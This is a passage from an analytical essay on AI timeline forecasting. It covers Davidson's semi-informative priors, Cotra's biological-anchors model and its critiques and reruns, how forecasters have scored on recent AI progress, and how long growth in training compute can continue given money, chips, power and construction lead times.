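A forecaster who distrusts both expert opinion and compute-based forecasts can still use the evidence that people have tried for decades to build AGI and have not succeeded. Tom Davidson took this approach in *Report on Semi-informative Priors* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy two years before his model of partial automation. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

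He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Each year this person learns how much effort went into AI research and that nobody has succeeded yet. He then asks how likely this person should think success is in the years ahead.

An old formula, Laplace's rule of succession, answers questions of this kind. After n failures and no successes, it puts the chance of success on the next attempt at 1 ÷ (n + 2). If each year counts as one attempt, that gives AGI a 50 percent chance in the field's very first year, which is absurd. Davidson replaces the 2 with a larger number, m, so that the chance in the first year is 1 ÷ m:

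chance of success in the next year = 1 ÷ (n + m)

chance of success within the next t years = t ÷ (n + m + t − 1)

To choose m, he looked at how often people have achieved other difficult things: ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, inventions that transformed work and society, and well-known mathematical conjectures that somebody eventually proved. He settled on a first-year chance of about 1 in 300, and thought anything from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 was reasonable.

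The years from 1956 to 2020 count as 65 failures. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the formula gives a probability of 16 ÷ (65 + 300 + 15), or about 4 percent, for the 16 years up to the end of 2036. A first-year chance of 1 in 100 raises this to 9 percent, and 1 in 1,000 lowers it to 1.5 percent. Laplace's original rule gives about 20 percent.

Calendar years may be a poor measure of attempts, because far more people work on AI now than in 1970. In other versions, Davidson counts an attempt each time the field's total research effort, or the compute behind its largest system, grows by 1 percent. Both have grown quickly, so the coming years contain many attempts and the chance of success rises. Weighing all the versions together, he estimated the chance of success at about 8 percent by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent, and about 20 percent by 2100.

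These numbers put the median after 2050. In the calendar version, the chance of success reaches 50 percent only after another n + m − 1 years, which is 364 with Davidson's settings. Even Laplace's rule, which gives far too high a probability at the start, puts the median in 2086. The method affects mid-century forecasts indirectly, because a forecaster can start from a low figure like Davidson's and ask how much evidence it should take to move away from it. Karnofsky's belief that an extraordinary claim carries a burden of proof works in much the same way.

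Davidson designed the method to ignore most of what people know about AI. It counts every year without AGI as the same kind of failure. The calendar version's chance of AGI in the following year therefore falls from 1 in 365 at the end of 2020 to 1 in 371 at the end of 2026, even though AI went from GPT-3 to solving famous open problems in mathematics over those years. The method is a sensible starting point for someone who knows nothing about how the work is going, but forecasters now have a great deal of other evidence to add.

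### How well these groups have forecast AI so far

Nobody can check a forecast for 2050 yet, but many of the panel's near-term forecasts can now be checked. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions by superforecasters, the public, AI experts and company leaders. Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, also scored his own predictions. The table shows some of the forecasts he checked.

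| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd, higher than most: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd, well above each group's average: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software tasks that AI completes with 80% success | Most panelists: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | About 3 hours in spring 2026 |
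| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most panelists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were usually slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks that anyone who took company leaders' promises for the next six months and assumed they would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

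The largest error concerned mathematics. In the 2024 researcher survey that Todd cites, the median date for AI to solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. The panel expected this sooner, giving a 60 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. AI seems to have solved one, on the equations that describe how fluids flow, in September 2026. Todd had given a 7 percent chance of this happening by the end of 2027. He had expected a bigger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

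Todd's verdict on company leaders looks generous next to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks prominent public predictions. By September 2026, four of the five predictions it had settled had failed. Three of the four came from company leaders: Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90 percent of code, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The two assessments differ partly because the ledger marks a prediction wrong once its deadline passes, while Todd is fairly relaxed about a delay of a year. The ledger also covers the most prominent claims, which are likely to be the boldest.

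The ledger's fourth failure is more relevant to mid-century forecasts. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, but occupations have resisted AI much longer than benchmarks have. Todd's scoring shows that most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, even those who had underestimated what AI could do.

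The short-term record is only limited evidence against a date like 2050. It does show that superforecasters and experts expected technical progress to be slower than it was. Todd partly attributes his own errors to uncertainty in early 2025, when nobody could tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He often forecast something halfway between the faster and slower trends, and the faster one continued. If most of the panel did the same, the misses on mathematics, programming and task length are largely one mistake repeated, which makes them weaker evidence about the forecasters' general judgment than their number suggests. They also cover only 18 months, in which AI progress happened to speed up.

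How much the 2050 date should move depends on why the experts expected the wait to be 24 years. If they assumed steady technical progress and the true pace is twice as fast, the wait shrinks to 12 years and the date becomes 2038. If half of the wait was for data, regulation and other things that don't speed up with the technology, only the other half shrinks, so the wait is 18 years and the date becomes 2044. The survey results don't show which of these the experts assumed.

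By April 2026 the panel's members could see that many of their first forecasts had been too low, but they revised their views only slightly. Among people who took part in both surveys, the experts' average rating of AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on Silver's scale, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The experts' median forecast of the time horizon at 80 percent success was 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, but METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for an Anthropic model while the survey was still open. Both surveys came before the mathematical results of the autumn and METR's report on Anthropic, so the 2050 date doesn't reflect the evidence behind the 2027 forecasts.

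Good short-term forecasting may also be a different skill from dating AGI. Superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions, where they stayed accurate for several years, but they were among the least accurate groups on AI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, raises the same issue about AI forecasters, which now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. Researchers don't yet know how quickly that accuracy declines on other kinds of questions. If AGI appears in the next few years, that will count heavily against the panel, but if the panel is right, nobody will be able to confirm it for another two decades.

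## How far the date moves when the assumptions change

Cotra's 2050 and Davidson's dates came from calculations that other people can repeat with different numbers. Several people have done so, and by changing only the inputs to the two models they got medians from 2028 to about 2090. Nobody can tell which belief produced the expert panel's 2050, because the panelists gave dates without calculations.

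### A simplified example from 2020

Suppose that in 2020 a forecaster expected effective compute to multiply by 3.6 every year and transformative AI to arrive in 2050. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander gives 3.6 as the yearly growth that Cotra and Davidson assumed. The rest of the example is much simpler than either of their models. Growth of 3.6x adds 0.556 orders of magnitude a year (the base-10 logarithm of 3.6), or 16.7 over 30 years. The forecaster must therefore believe that transformative AI takes 16.7 orders of magnitude more effective compute than labs could afford in 2020.

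The table keeps that gap fixed and varies the growth rate. The last row uses Alexander's figure for actual growth, 10.7x, which comes from Epoch AI's data.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Orders of magnitude gained per year | Date | Delay if the requirement is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0x | 0.48 | 2055 | 2.1 years |
| 3.6x | 0.56 | 2050 | 1.8 years |
| 10.7x | 1.03 | 2036 | 1.0 year |

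Two forecasters can arrive at 2050 and 2055 because one assumes that computing power grows 3.6x a year and the other assumes 3.0x. For the first forecaster to reach 2055 by changing the computing requirement instead, the requirement would have to be 600 times higher. Errors in the growth rate have such a large effect because they compound. A growth rate that is 20 percent too high adds a new error every year, whereas a requirement that is too low by a factor of ten introduces that error only once.

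Faster growth also makes the date depend less on the assumed computing requirement. Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart. With growth of 3.6x a year, that gap moves the date by 23 years, and with 10.7x it moves the date by less than 13.

The 10.7x combines 3.6x annual growth in the physical compute used in the largest training runs with a 3.0x annual gain in algorithmic efficiency. Together they close the gap of 16.7 orders of magnitude in about 16 years. Compute alone would take 30 years and better algorithms alone 35, so losing either one would roughly double the wait. This calculation treats the two as independent, although labs use compute to find better algorithms. By coincidence, physical compute alone grew as fast as Cotra and Davidson had expected compute and algorithms to grow together, so the example would still give 2050 if algorithms had stopped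 improving in 2020.

### The tournament forecasters' inputs

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on catastrophic risks with 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters. A few of the questions were close to the inputs of Cotra's model. Hadshar and the institute put the superforecasters' median answers to those questions into the model and left the rest of it unchanged, including the compute requirement.

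| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending on the largest run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Better algorithms halve the requirement every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

With the superforecasters' inputs, the chance that somebody can afford the necessary compute is about 3 percent by 2030, 20 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2100. The median moves to about 2090. Hadshar also ran the model with the fastest and slowest inputs inside a 90 percent confidence interval for the superforecasters' medians. The fastest inputs gave a date of about 2065, and the slowest gave a date after 2100.

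Spending accounts for more of the delay than any other input, followed by the price of compute. Cotra worked backwards from what a company or government might eventually pay for a transformative model, while many of the superforecasters estimated the current cost of a training run and applied a modest multiplier. The superforecasters also started from a lower level. Multiplying their estimates of FLOP per dollar and the cost of a run gives a largest run of about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 150 times smaller than Cotra's.

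The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but this barely moved the date. When Hadshar tested a slower rate, the results hardly changed, probably because Cotra's model caps algorithmic gains. Better algorithms can reduce her medium-horizon requirement by a factor of a thousand at most, and if they halve it every 1.6 years, they reach that limit in 16 years. After that, only lower prices and higher spending can increase the available compute relative to the requirement, and at the superforecasters' rates a tenfold increase takes about nine years. A requirement ten times higher would then delay the date by about nine years, compared with one year in the example at 10.7x.

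The superforecasters' slower inputs soon looked too low. The tournament ended in October 2022, and Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run of 2023 cost about $61 million, well above their forecast of $35 million for 2024. Compute was also already cheaper than they or Cotra had expected. Some participants used old price data and so unknowingly forecast that compute would become more expensive than it already was. The question specified a chip's retail price, but large companies pay perhaps a half or a third of that. This explains much of the gap between the superforecasters and Cotra on FLOP per dollar, but not the gap on spending.

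The superforecasters themselves were far more sceptical than the 2090 date suggests. With their inputs, the model gives a 35 percent chance of affordable compute by 2070. When asked directly, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75 percent chance of transformative AI by then, defined strictly as a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by more than 15 percent. They gave a 3 percent chance by 2100, which makes no sense, since anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. Most of them had probably not thought in terms of compute.

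Cotra's spreadsheet has also produced an earlier date than hers. One forecaster recalled in a forum discussion that, when it came out, he changed each input to the value he thought most accurate and got a median of about 2030. Another participant asked what use the model was if a person could get 2030 or 2050 from it equally well, and why not admit that the intuition came first and the inputs followed. The forecaster replied that he remembered the model changing his intuitions, though he found it hard to be sure.

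Changing the assumptions can move the date from 2030 to 2090, but that doesn't make every date equally defensible. Most of the inputs can be measured, and the data now favour values that give earlier dates. Readers can still reasonably suspect that a forecaster chose the inputs to get a particular date, because anyone who adjusts five uncertain inputs can see the date move while doing it.

### Davidson's model with newer data

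In 2025 John Crox reran Davidson's model with data from 2020 to 2025 that Davidson and Cotra did not have. In the first of two changes, he raised the growth rate of effective compute to about 12-fold a year, because physical compute in the largest training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithms had been getting about three times as efficient each year. This moved the model's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034.

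Then he lowered the compute requirement. Davidson had guessed 10³⁶ FLOP, mostly from biological anchors. Crox started from the AI of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and estimated that it could automate about 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research. He put its effective compute at about 10²⁷ FLOP. Davidson's central estimate was that going from 1 percent automation to 100 percent takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute, and a system at 2.5 percent is already partway there. Crox calculated a requirement of about 2 × 10³² FLOP, 5,000 times lower than Davidson's. This change alone moved the date to 2032, and both changes together moved it to late 2028.

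Lowering the requirement and raising the growth rate together save less time than the sum of their separate effects. The lower requirement brings the date forward by about eight years at the old growth rate, but only about six at the new one. The worked example has the same pattern, because lowering the requirement by an order of magnitude saves fewer years when labs increase computing power faster.

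The growth rates come from measurements, but the 2.5 percent is mostly judgement. Crox had METR's tests of AI on research tasks and interviews with AI researchers, but he admitted that the number was hard to base on evidence. He thought values between 1 and 10 percent would not move the date much, but 0.25 or 15 percent would. In his fastest scenario, AI could do 10 percent of research tasks in 2024 and would automate all tasks by the end of 2026. That date is about to pass without full automation. His slowest scenario put it around 2035.

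Crox writes that effective compute grew about 2.5x a year in the original model, while Alexander uses 3.6x for both Cotra and Davidson. The lower figure is the growth rate in the interactive version of Davidson's model at its original settings. In that version, the world economy grows by 3 percent a year, the share of it spent on chips by 19 percent and the share of chips used for training by 55 percent. Multiplied together, these make physical compute grow 1.9x a year. Algorithms improve by about 1.25x a year, bringing the total to just under 2.4x, and very slow gains in chip efficiency add a little more.

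Alexander's 3.6x counts the falling price of compute separately. If the price halves every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, a dollar buys 1.32 times as much compute each year, which would turn 2.4x into about 3.1x. Prices therefore explain most of the difference between the two figures. The rest probably comes from different assumptions about spending.

If the worked example assumes growth of 2.5x a year, a date of 2050 implies a gap of 11.9 orders of magnitude instead of 16.7. This is closer to the gap in Cotra's actual model, which Alexander puts at about twelve orders of magnitude. At 10.7x a year, labs would cross 11.9 orders of magnitude by about 2032. The example's date of 2036 is therefore probably later than Cotra's model would give with the right growth rate, because the example starts from too wide a gap.

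### Whether the result rests on Moore's law

The blogger nostalgebraist thought Cotra's long report concealed how much its answer depended on a single trend. In Alexander's summary, nostalgebraist saw the model as a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law continues. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but people often use the name for any steady fall in the price of computing. If compute keeps getting cheaper for long enough, labs will be able to afford any amount the model requires, even an amount based on repeating the whole of evolution.

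nostalgebraist varied only how far the price of compute falls. If it falls as far as Cotra forecast, the model gives a 78 percent chance that the required compute will be affordable by 2100. If the price falls by a factor of 864 and then stops, the chance is 52 percent. If the price never falls, the chance is still 34 percent, because spending rises and algorithms improve. Even free compute would raise the chance only to about 88 percent, mostly because Cotra reserved a 10 percent probability for requirements above every anchor.

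The 34 percent assumes no improvement in price, and the 18-percentage-point increase comes from an improvement of almost three orders of magnitude. Another critic thought the 34 percent already assumed a 144-fold improvement, so that a further sixfold gain seemed to add the 18 points, and he called the results nonsense. He corrected his post after a reader pointed out the mistake.

That reader, who disclosed that Cotra is his wife, also defended the model. He argued that the compute requirement spans about 20 orders of magnitude, so each tenfold fall in the price of compute should add around 5 percentage points to the probability, which roughly fits the figures. He agreed that the price was very uncertain, but thought this mattered less than the uncertainty about training, because physics limits how far the price can fall and ordinary technological progress makes a very small fall unlikely.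 He added that a lower chance of transformative AI by 2100 would barely affect the chance over the next 10 or 20 years.

He was right about the near term, but the median moves much later. At Cotra's pace, the price of compute would not have fallen 864-fold until the 2040s, so stopping the decline there hardly changes the chance of transformative AI by 2040. But if the chance by 2100 is only 52 percent, the median can't be much earlier than 2100, compared with 2052 in her best-guess model. Her curve is so flat after the middle of the century that a small loss of probability moves the median by more than 40 years. Comparing only the medians therefore exaggerates how much the two versions disagree.

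Alexander never fully understood the objection. He argues that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor hits the Earth first, and that the model is still useful if we grant them. He also thinks AI is on course to reach the requirement before Moore's law breaks down, in which case the long-run price of compute won't matter much. But he credits nostalgebraist with seeing that an elaborate model can depend on one or two rough guesses. Nostalgebraist had mentioned algorithmic progress in passing as another of those guesses.

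### How much the model narrows the uncertainty

Matthew Barnett called Cotra's report the most useful he had seen on the subject, but thought it should change few people's minds. Before 2020, he believed that advanced AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away. In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, he explains why his view was much the same after reading it.

His main complaint is that Cotra was careful about uncertainty in only one part of the model. She gave the compute requirement a distribution, with some probability everywhere from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP, but used single best guesses for the price of compute, spending and algorithms. Her final curve therefore reflects her uncertainty about the requirement, but not about how fast labs would approach it. The worked example suggests this omission is serious, since raising growth from 3.6x to 10.7x moves the date by 14 years.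 Cotra did try faster and slower values separately, but her headline probabilities don't include them.

Barnett also doubted that the price of compute would go back to falling as fast as Cotra assumed. He gave about a 20 percent chance that the decline would speed up within 20 years and stay fast for another 30. He thought that if hardware improved more slowly, algorithms might too. With both corrections, the forecast would be later and cover a wider range of dates.

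A commenter accepted the first correction but argued that the extra uncertainty should also have made Barnett think arrival by 2030 was more likely, because it widens the distribution on both sides. The same commenter doubted the hardware correction, because AI labs buy specialised chips whose price for AI work could fall faster than the price of computing in general.

Events have supported Barnett's point about uncertainty but not the direction in which he moved the date, because the growth rates turned out to be much faster than Cotra assumed. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote in 2022 that "the uncertainty from the model is probably too low," for the same reason as Barnett. He got the direction right, expecting algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did. Cotra's model gave only an 8 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030, and Alexander suggests that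 proper distributions for the growth rates would have made early dates more likely.

Epoch AI's 2023 model estimates the training required using a method by Barnett and Besiroglu. The method estimates how much training a language model would need before a human judge had to read something like a whole scientific paper to tell its work from an expert's. Each run of the simulation draws growth rates for spending, hardware and algorithms from distributions, along with limits on how far each can go. For algorithms, the model relies on a historical estimate of about 2.5x improvement a year, with an 80 percent range from 1.75x to 6x.

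The model's median was 2029, with a 10th to 90th percentile range of 2025 to 2084. It gave a 57 percent chance by 2030 and 85 percent by 2050. It used newer data and a different requirement from Cotra's, so the distributions can't be the only reason for the earlier date. Epoch AI warned that the result was an extrapolation of trends and not its considered view. The range of nearly 60 years also supports Barnett's comment about Cotra's model that a calculation of this kind leaves a forecaster almost as uncertain as before.

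In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the criticisms he had received but still finds the method useful, because it shows that even very high compute requirements will probably become affordable this century. Barnett replied to an earlier version of this argument that it, too, depends on the price of compute. With Cotra's conservative inputs, labs don't come close to affording the compute that the evolution anchor requires by 2100. The upper bound therefore depends on the same assumptions as the median, and the tournament's inputs would weaken that bound a great deal.

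### Where Cotra's forecast went wrong

Alexander argued in 2026 that Cotra and Davidson's main error was about algorithmic progress, not compute. They were nearly right about how fast spending would grow and how fast the price of compute would fall. They ignored the possibility that labs could also train for longer, which made their forecasts slightly less accurate. They expected algorithms to become only about 30 percent more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200 percent.

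In the worked example, assumed total growth of 3.6x gives a date of 2050. If algorithms contributed a factor of 1.3 to that growth, physical compute contributed a factor of 2.8, but compute actually grew 3.6x. Correcting only compute raises total growth to 4.7x and moves the date to 2045. Correcting only algorithms raises total growth to 8.3x and moves the date to 2038. Correcting both moves it to 2036. Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the shortfall in assumed growth.

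By the same figures, compute did more than algorithms to improve AI, supplying slightly more than half of the growth in effective compute. Cotra had expected most of the growth in compute, so it caused little of the error in her date.

Her estimate of algorithmic progress started from the image-recognition study, which implies that efficiency grew 1.7x a year. She lowered this to between 1.2x and 1.4x for transformative AI, and that adjustment explains about a third of the error. The rest came from the study itself, which measured how much less computing power newer networks needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. According to Alexander, later research found that algorithmic progress can look ten times faster or slower depending on the task. Researchers have already made most of the obvious improvements on an easy task like matching AlexNet. Frontier work has more room for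 improvement, so progress there was faster.

Cotra acknowledged that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, and that some readers might reasonably adjust the figure in the opposite direction. Alexander doesn't fault her honesty, but thinks she put her effort into the wrong part. Most of her work went into the anchors, yet removing all but the medium-horizon one barely changes the dates, because the high and low anchors cancel out. He can't tell whether that happened through good method or luck.

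A faster rate for algorithms would not have been enough by itself, because Cotra capped their total improvement. At 3.0x a year, algorithms reach the thousandfold cap for the medium-horizon anchor in a little over six years, by 2026. GPT-3 was 11 orders of magnitude short of that anchor's requirement. Without the cap, steady growth at the actual rates would close that gap by late 2030. The cap delays this until 2034, because compute has to cover eight of the 11 orders of magnitude on its own.

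Crox's rerun also gives less support than Alexander suggests to the claim that algorithms were the main error. Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers. But the new growth rates alone only brought the date to late 2034, and about half of the total change came from the lower requirement. Crox's corrections to the two growth rates were also nearly the same size, raising physical compute growth from 1.9x to between 4x and 5x and algorithm growth from about 1.25x to 3x. The claim is well supported for the assumptions in Alexander's own comparison, but in Davidson's interactive model, compute and the requirement mattered at least as much as algorithms.

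The rate of algorithmic progress is hard to measure. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing models from different years that used different amounts of compute. This method underestimates progress if the labs with the largest training runs also have the best methods, and overestimates it if smaller developers do. Whitfill and colleagues found a range from about twofold to 37-fold a year. With physical compute growing 3.6x, that range puts the date in the worked example anywhere from 2028 to 2039.

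## How long compute can keep growing

In the worked example that dates transformative AI to 2036, physical compute grows 3.6x a year throughout. At that rate, the largest training run would grow more than 300,000-fold between 2026 and 2036 alone. Companies have kept up this pace by spending more, buying better chips, running them longer and taking a larger share of the world's chip supply. Some of these sources of growth will run out much sooner than others.

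### Where the growth comes from

The compute used to train leading language models has grown 5x a year since 2020 (90 percent interval: 4x to 6x), according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026. The cost of training has risen 3.5x a year, and the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen about 1.49x a year since 2023. Together, these two trends would increase compute 5.2x a year, close to the measured rate.

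Part of the extra money pays for time. Epoch AI finds that training runs have become about 1.4x longer each year since 2020. Since cost rises in proportion to length, the 3.5x splits into 1.4x for longer runs and 2.5x for more chips, measured by their cost:

5x ≈ 2.5x (more spending on chips) × 1.4x (longer runs) × 1.5x (cheaper calculation)

A company can also enlarge a training run by moving chips from other work instead of buying more. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. Only 9.6 percent of that paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, training data generation and unreleased models. Final runs made up 22.6 percent of the spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. These figures are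 snapshots, so they provide no growth rate to compare with the others.

Companies and the world as a whole have added compute more slowly than the largest runs have grown:

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models | 5x |
| Computing power OpenAI uses for all purposes, 2023 to 2025 | about 4x |
| Computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5x |

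The OpenAI figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which converts OpenAI's disclosures about electrical power into computing power. The computing power used in a training run can grow faster than its company's stock of chips only if the run uses a larger share of that stock. Similarly, a company's stock can grow faster than the world's only if the company holds a larger share of the world's chips. Once those shares stop rising, the largest runs can grow no faster than the world's supply of chips, unless they also last longer.

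### Longer runs and larger shares

Training runs will probably stop getting longer soon. A lab that starts a run earlier gives its chips more time to work, but it also commits itself to older chips and older methods. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3x a year and that chips give 1.35x as much performance per dollar, which together make 4.05x. If a run lasts L years and has to end on a fixed date, its effective compute is proportional to

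L ÷ 4.05^L

The best length for a training run is about 8.6 months. On the current trend, runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Growth in training compute would then fall from 5x to about 3.6x a year unless labs added chips faster. If AI is now speeding up algorithmic progress, the best length is shorter and labs may already be close to it.

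Putting more of a company's chips into one training run can provide at most one large increase in compute. OpenAI could have made its 2024 runs roughly ten times as big by stopping all its other research, but it would then have had no experiments to help it improve its algorithms. Companies also need chips to serve customers, and in 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute for this and half for research. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reported in April that Anthropic's servers were not keeping up with demand, so paying customers faced usage limits and outages. A company already short of chips for its customers can't easily move them to training.

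Labs have more room to take chips from the rest of the industry. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the computing power of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran other companies' models or the systems that select which posts and advertisements people see. If two labs with a 20 percent share quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, they will have 40 percent after two and a half years and more than 80 percent after five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. Epoch AI calculates that continuing to quadruple their compute every year would then require the world's spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year.

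### Money

That spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output. If it reached $1 trillion in 2027 and then doubled every year, it would be $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI has started to speed up economic growth dramatically by then. A forecaster who expects transformative AI before 2030 could accept that condition, but one who expects it in 2045 can't also assume spending will keep doubling until then.

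The leading labs' revenue has so far grown about as fast as their compute bills. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate of $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts its spending growth at 4x a year. At these rates, compute takes up most of the two companies' revenue, so their bills can't keep tripling unless revenue also triples or they borrow the difference. You and Bye see a possible slowdown in revenue growth within 2026, because combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter but took about four months to double again. They consider the underlying reports too imprecise to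 be sure.

Lenders have so far been willing to fund the growth in AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for data centres and chips for Anthropic, which announced the plan when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Of that debt, $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. Broadcom, which benefits when Google's chips sell, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of this if Anthropic stops paying. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that promise and charged 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent on the largest protected portion.

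The Information presents the opposite view, that capital has become the main bottleneck, in an article about a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These companies have to borrow heavily to buy the chips they rent out. Both views could be right, since a lab backed by Google and Broadcom can borrow on better terms than a smaller company. The backers themselves also have less cash to spare. Epoch AI calculated in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026.

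Money could become the limit by about 2030. A one-gigawatt data centre, about the size of the largest in 2026, costs $38 billion up front. If the largest training project costs that much in 2026 and the cost grows 2.5x a year, it reaches $95 billion in 2027, $238 billion in 2028, $594 billion in 2029 and about $1.5 trillion in 2030. A single project would then cost more than the whole industry spent on chips and data centres in 2026.

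The date depends heavily on the starting figure. A data centre can train many models over several years, so one run costs much less than the data centre. The writer Dror Poleg estimates from Epoch AI's data that the most expensive run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, counting only energy and that run's share of the hardware cost. If the cost of a run starts at $500 million and grows 2.5x a year, it passes $1 trillion in 2035. At 3.5x a year, the rate Epoch AI measures for training costs, it passes $1 trillion in 2033, or in 2029 if the starting figure is the cost of a whole data centre.

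### Chips, memory and electricity

Chip production limits how much compute AI labs can buy, however much money they have. An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the calculating, with stacks of very fast memory, and a process called advanced packaging joins them. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips took over 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and fast memory in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its most advanced logic dies. These companies could therefore get many more dies by outbidding the makers of phones and computers. But they already take most of the packaging and memory, so their supply of both can grow only about as fast as manufacturers expand production.

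Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI. The chip manufacturer TSMC expanded its packaging capacity about 2.6x during 2024 and 1.9x during 2025, based on the middle of the industry estimates Epoch AI uses. Epoch AI finds that memory's share of AI chip component costs rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025, while packaging's share fell. A memory shortage is one likely reason, though newer chips also carry more memory.

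American export controls restrict who can buy advanced chips, so they affect Chinese labs much more than the world's total compute. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest known AI data centre. The controls could delay Chinese AI by years but hardly change when the first transformative AI arrives, if an American lab builds it.

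Electricity is harder to redirect than chips. Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months (about 3.3x a year), and the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months (about 2.3x a year). The gap is consistent with chips' energy efficiency improving by roughly 40 percent a year, as Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports. Most of the growth in computing capacity still needs new power. It also needs sites with large grid connections and permits, which are scarce. This is partly why the company that provides Anthropic's data centres is working with several developers at once.

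The International Energy Agency projects much slower growth. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reported in November that, under governments' stated policies, the agency expects data centres of all kinds to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, roughly double the present amount. Epoch AI says AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide. If the figure is 30, and computing power grows 2.5x a year while efficiency grows 1.4x, AI will draw about 300 gigawatts after four years, or around 2,700 terawatt-hours a year if the chips run constantly. That is nearly three times the agency's figure for all data centres. Governments and companies could build more than the agency projects, but anyone who accepts its projection should expect compute to grow much more slowly well before 2030.

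### Why lead times slow growth

Larger expansions also take longer to build. Epoch AI estimates the lead time at each level of investment, from the decision to go ahead until the compute is available:

| What a lab needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
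| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch AI argues that long lead times slow the growth of compute because investors don't know how many chips they will want years ahead. If they knew in 2026 how many they would want in 2031, they could order the factories then, and the chips would arrive on schedule. Without that knowledge, Epoch AI argues, they will avoid risking hundreds of billions of dollars on a guess and will expand in steps, waiting to see what each step earned before starting the next. If a lab triples its compute with every step, its compute grows 3x a year when a step takes one year but only 1.7x a year when a step takes two, even if the lab never runs short of money.

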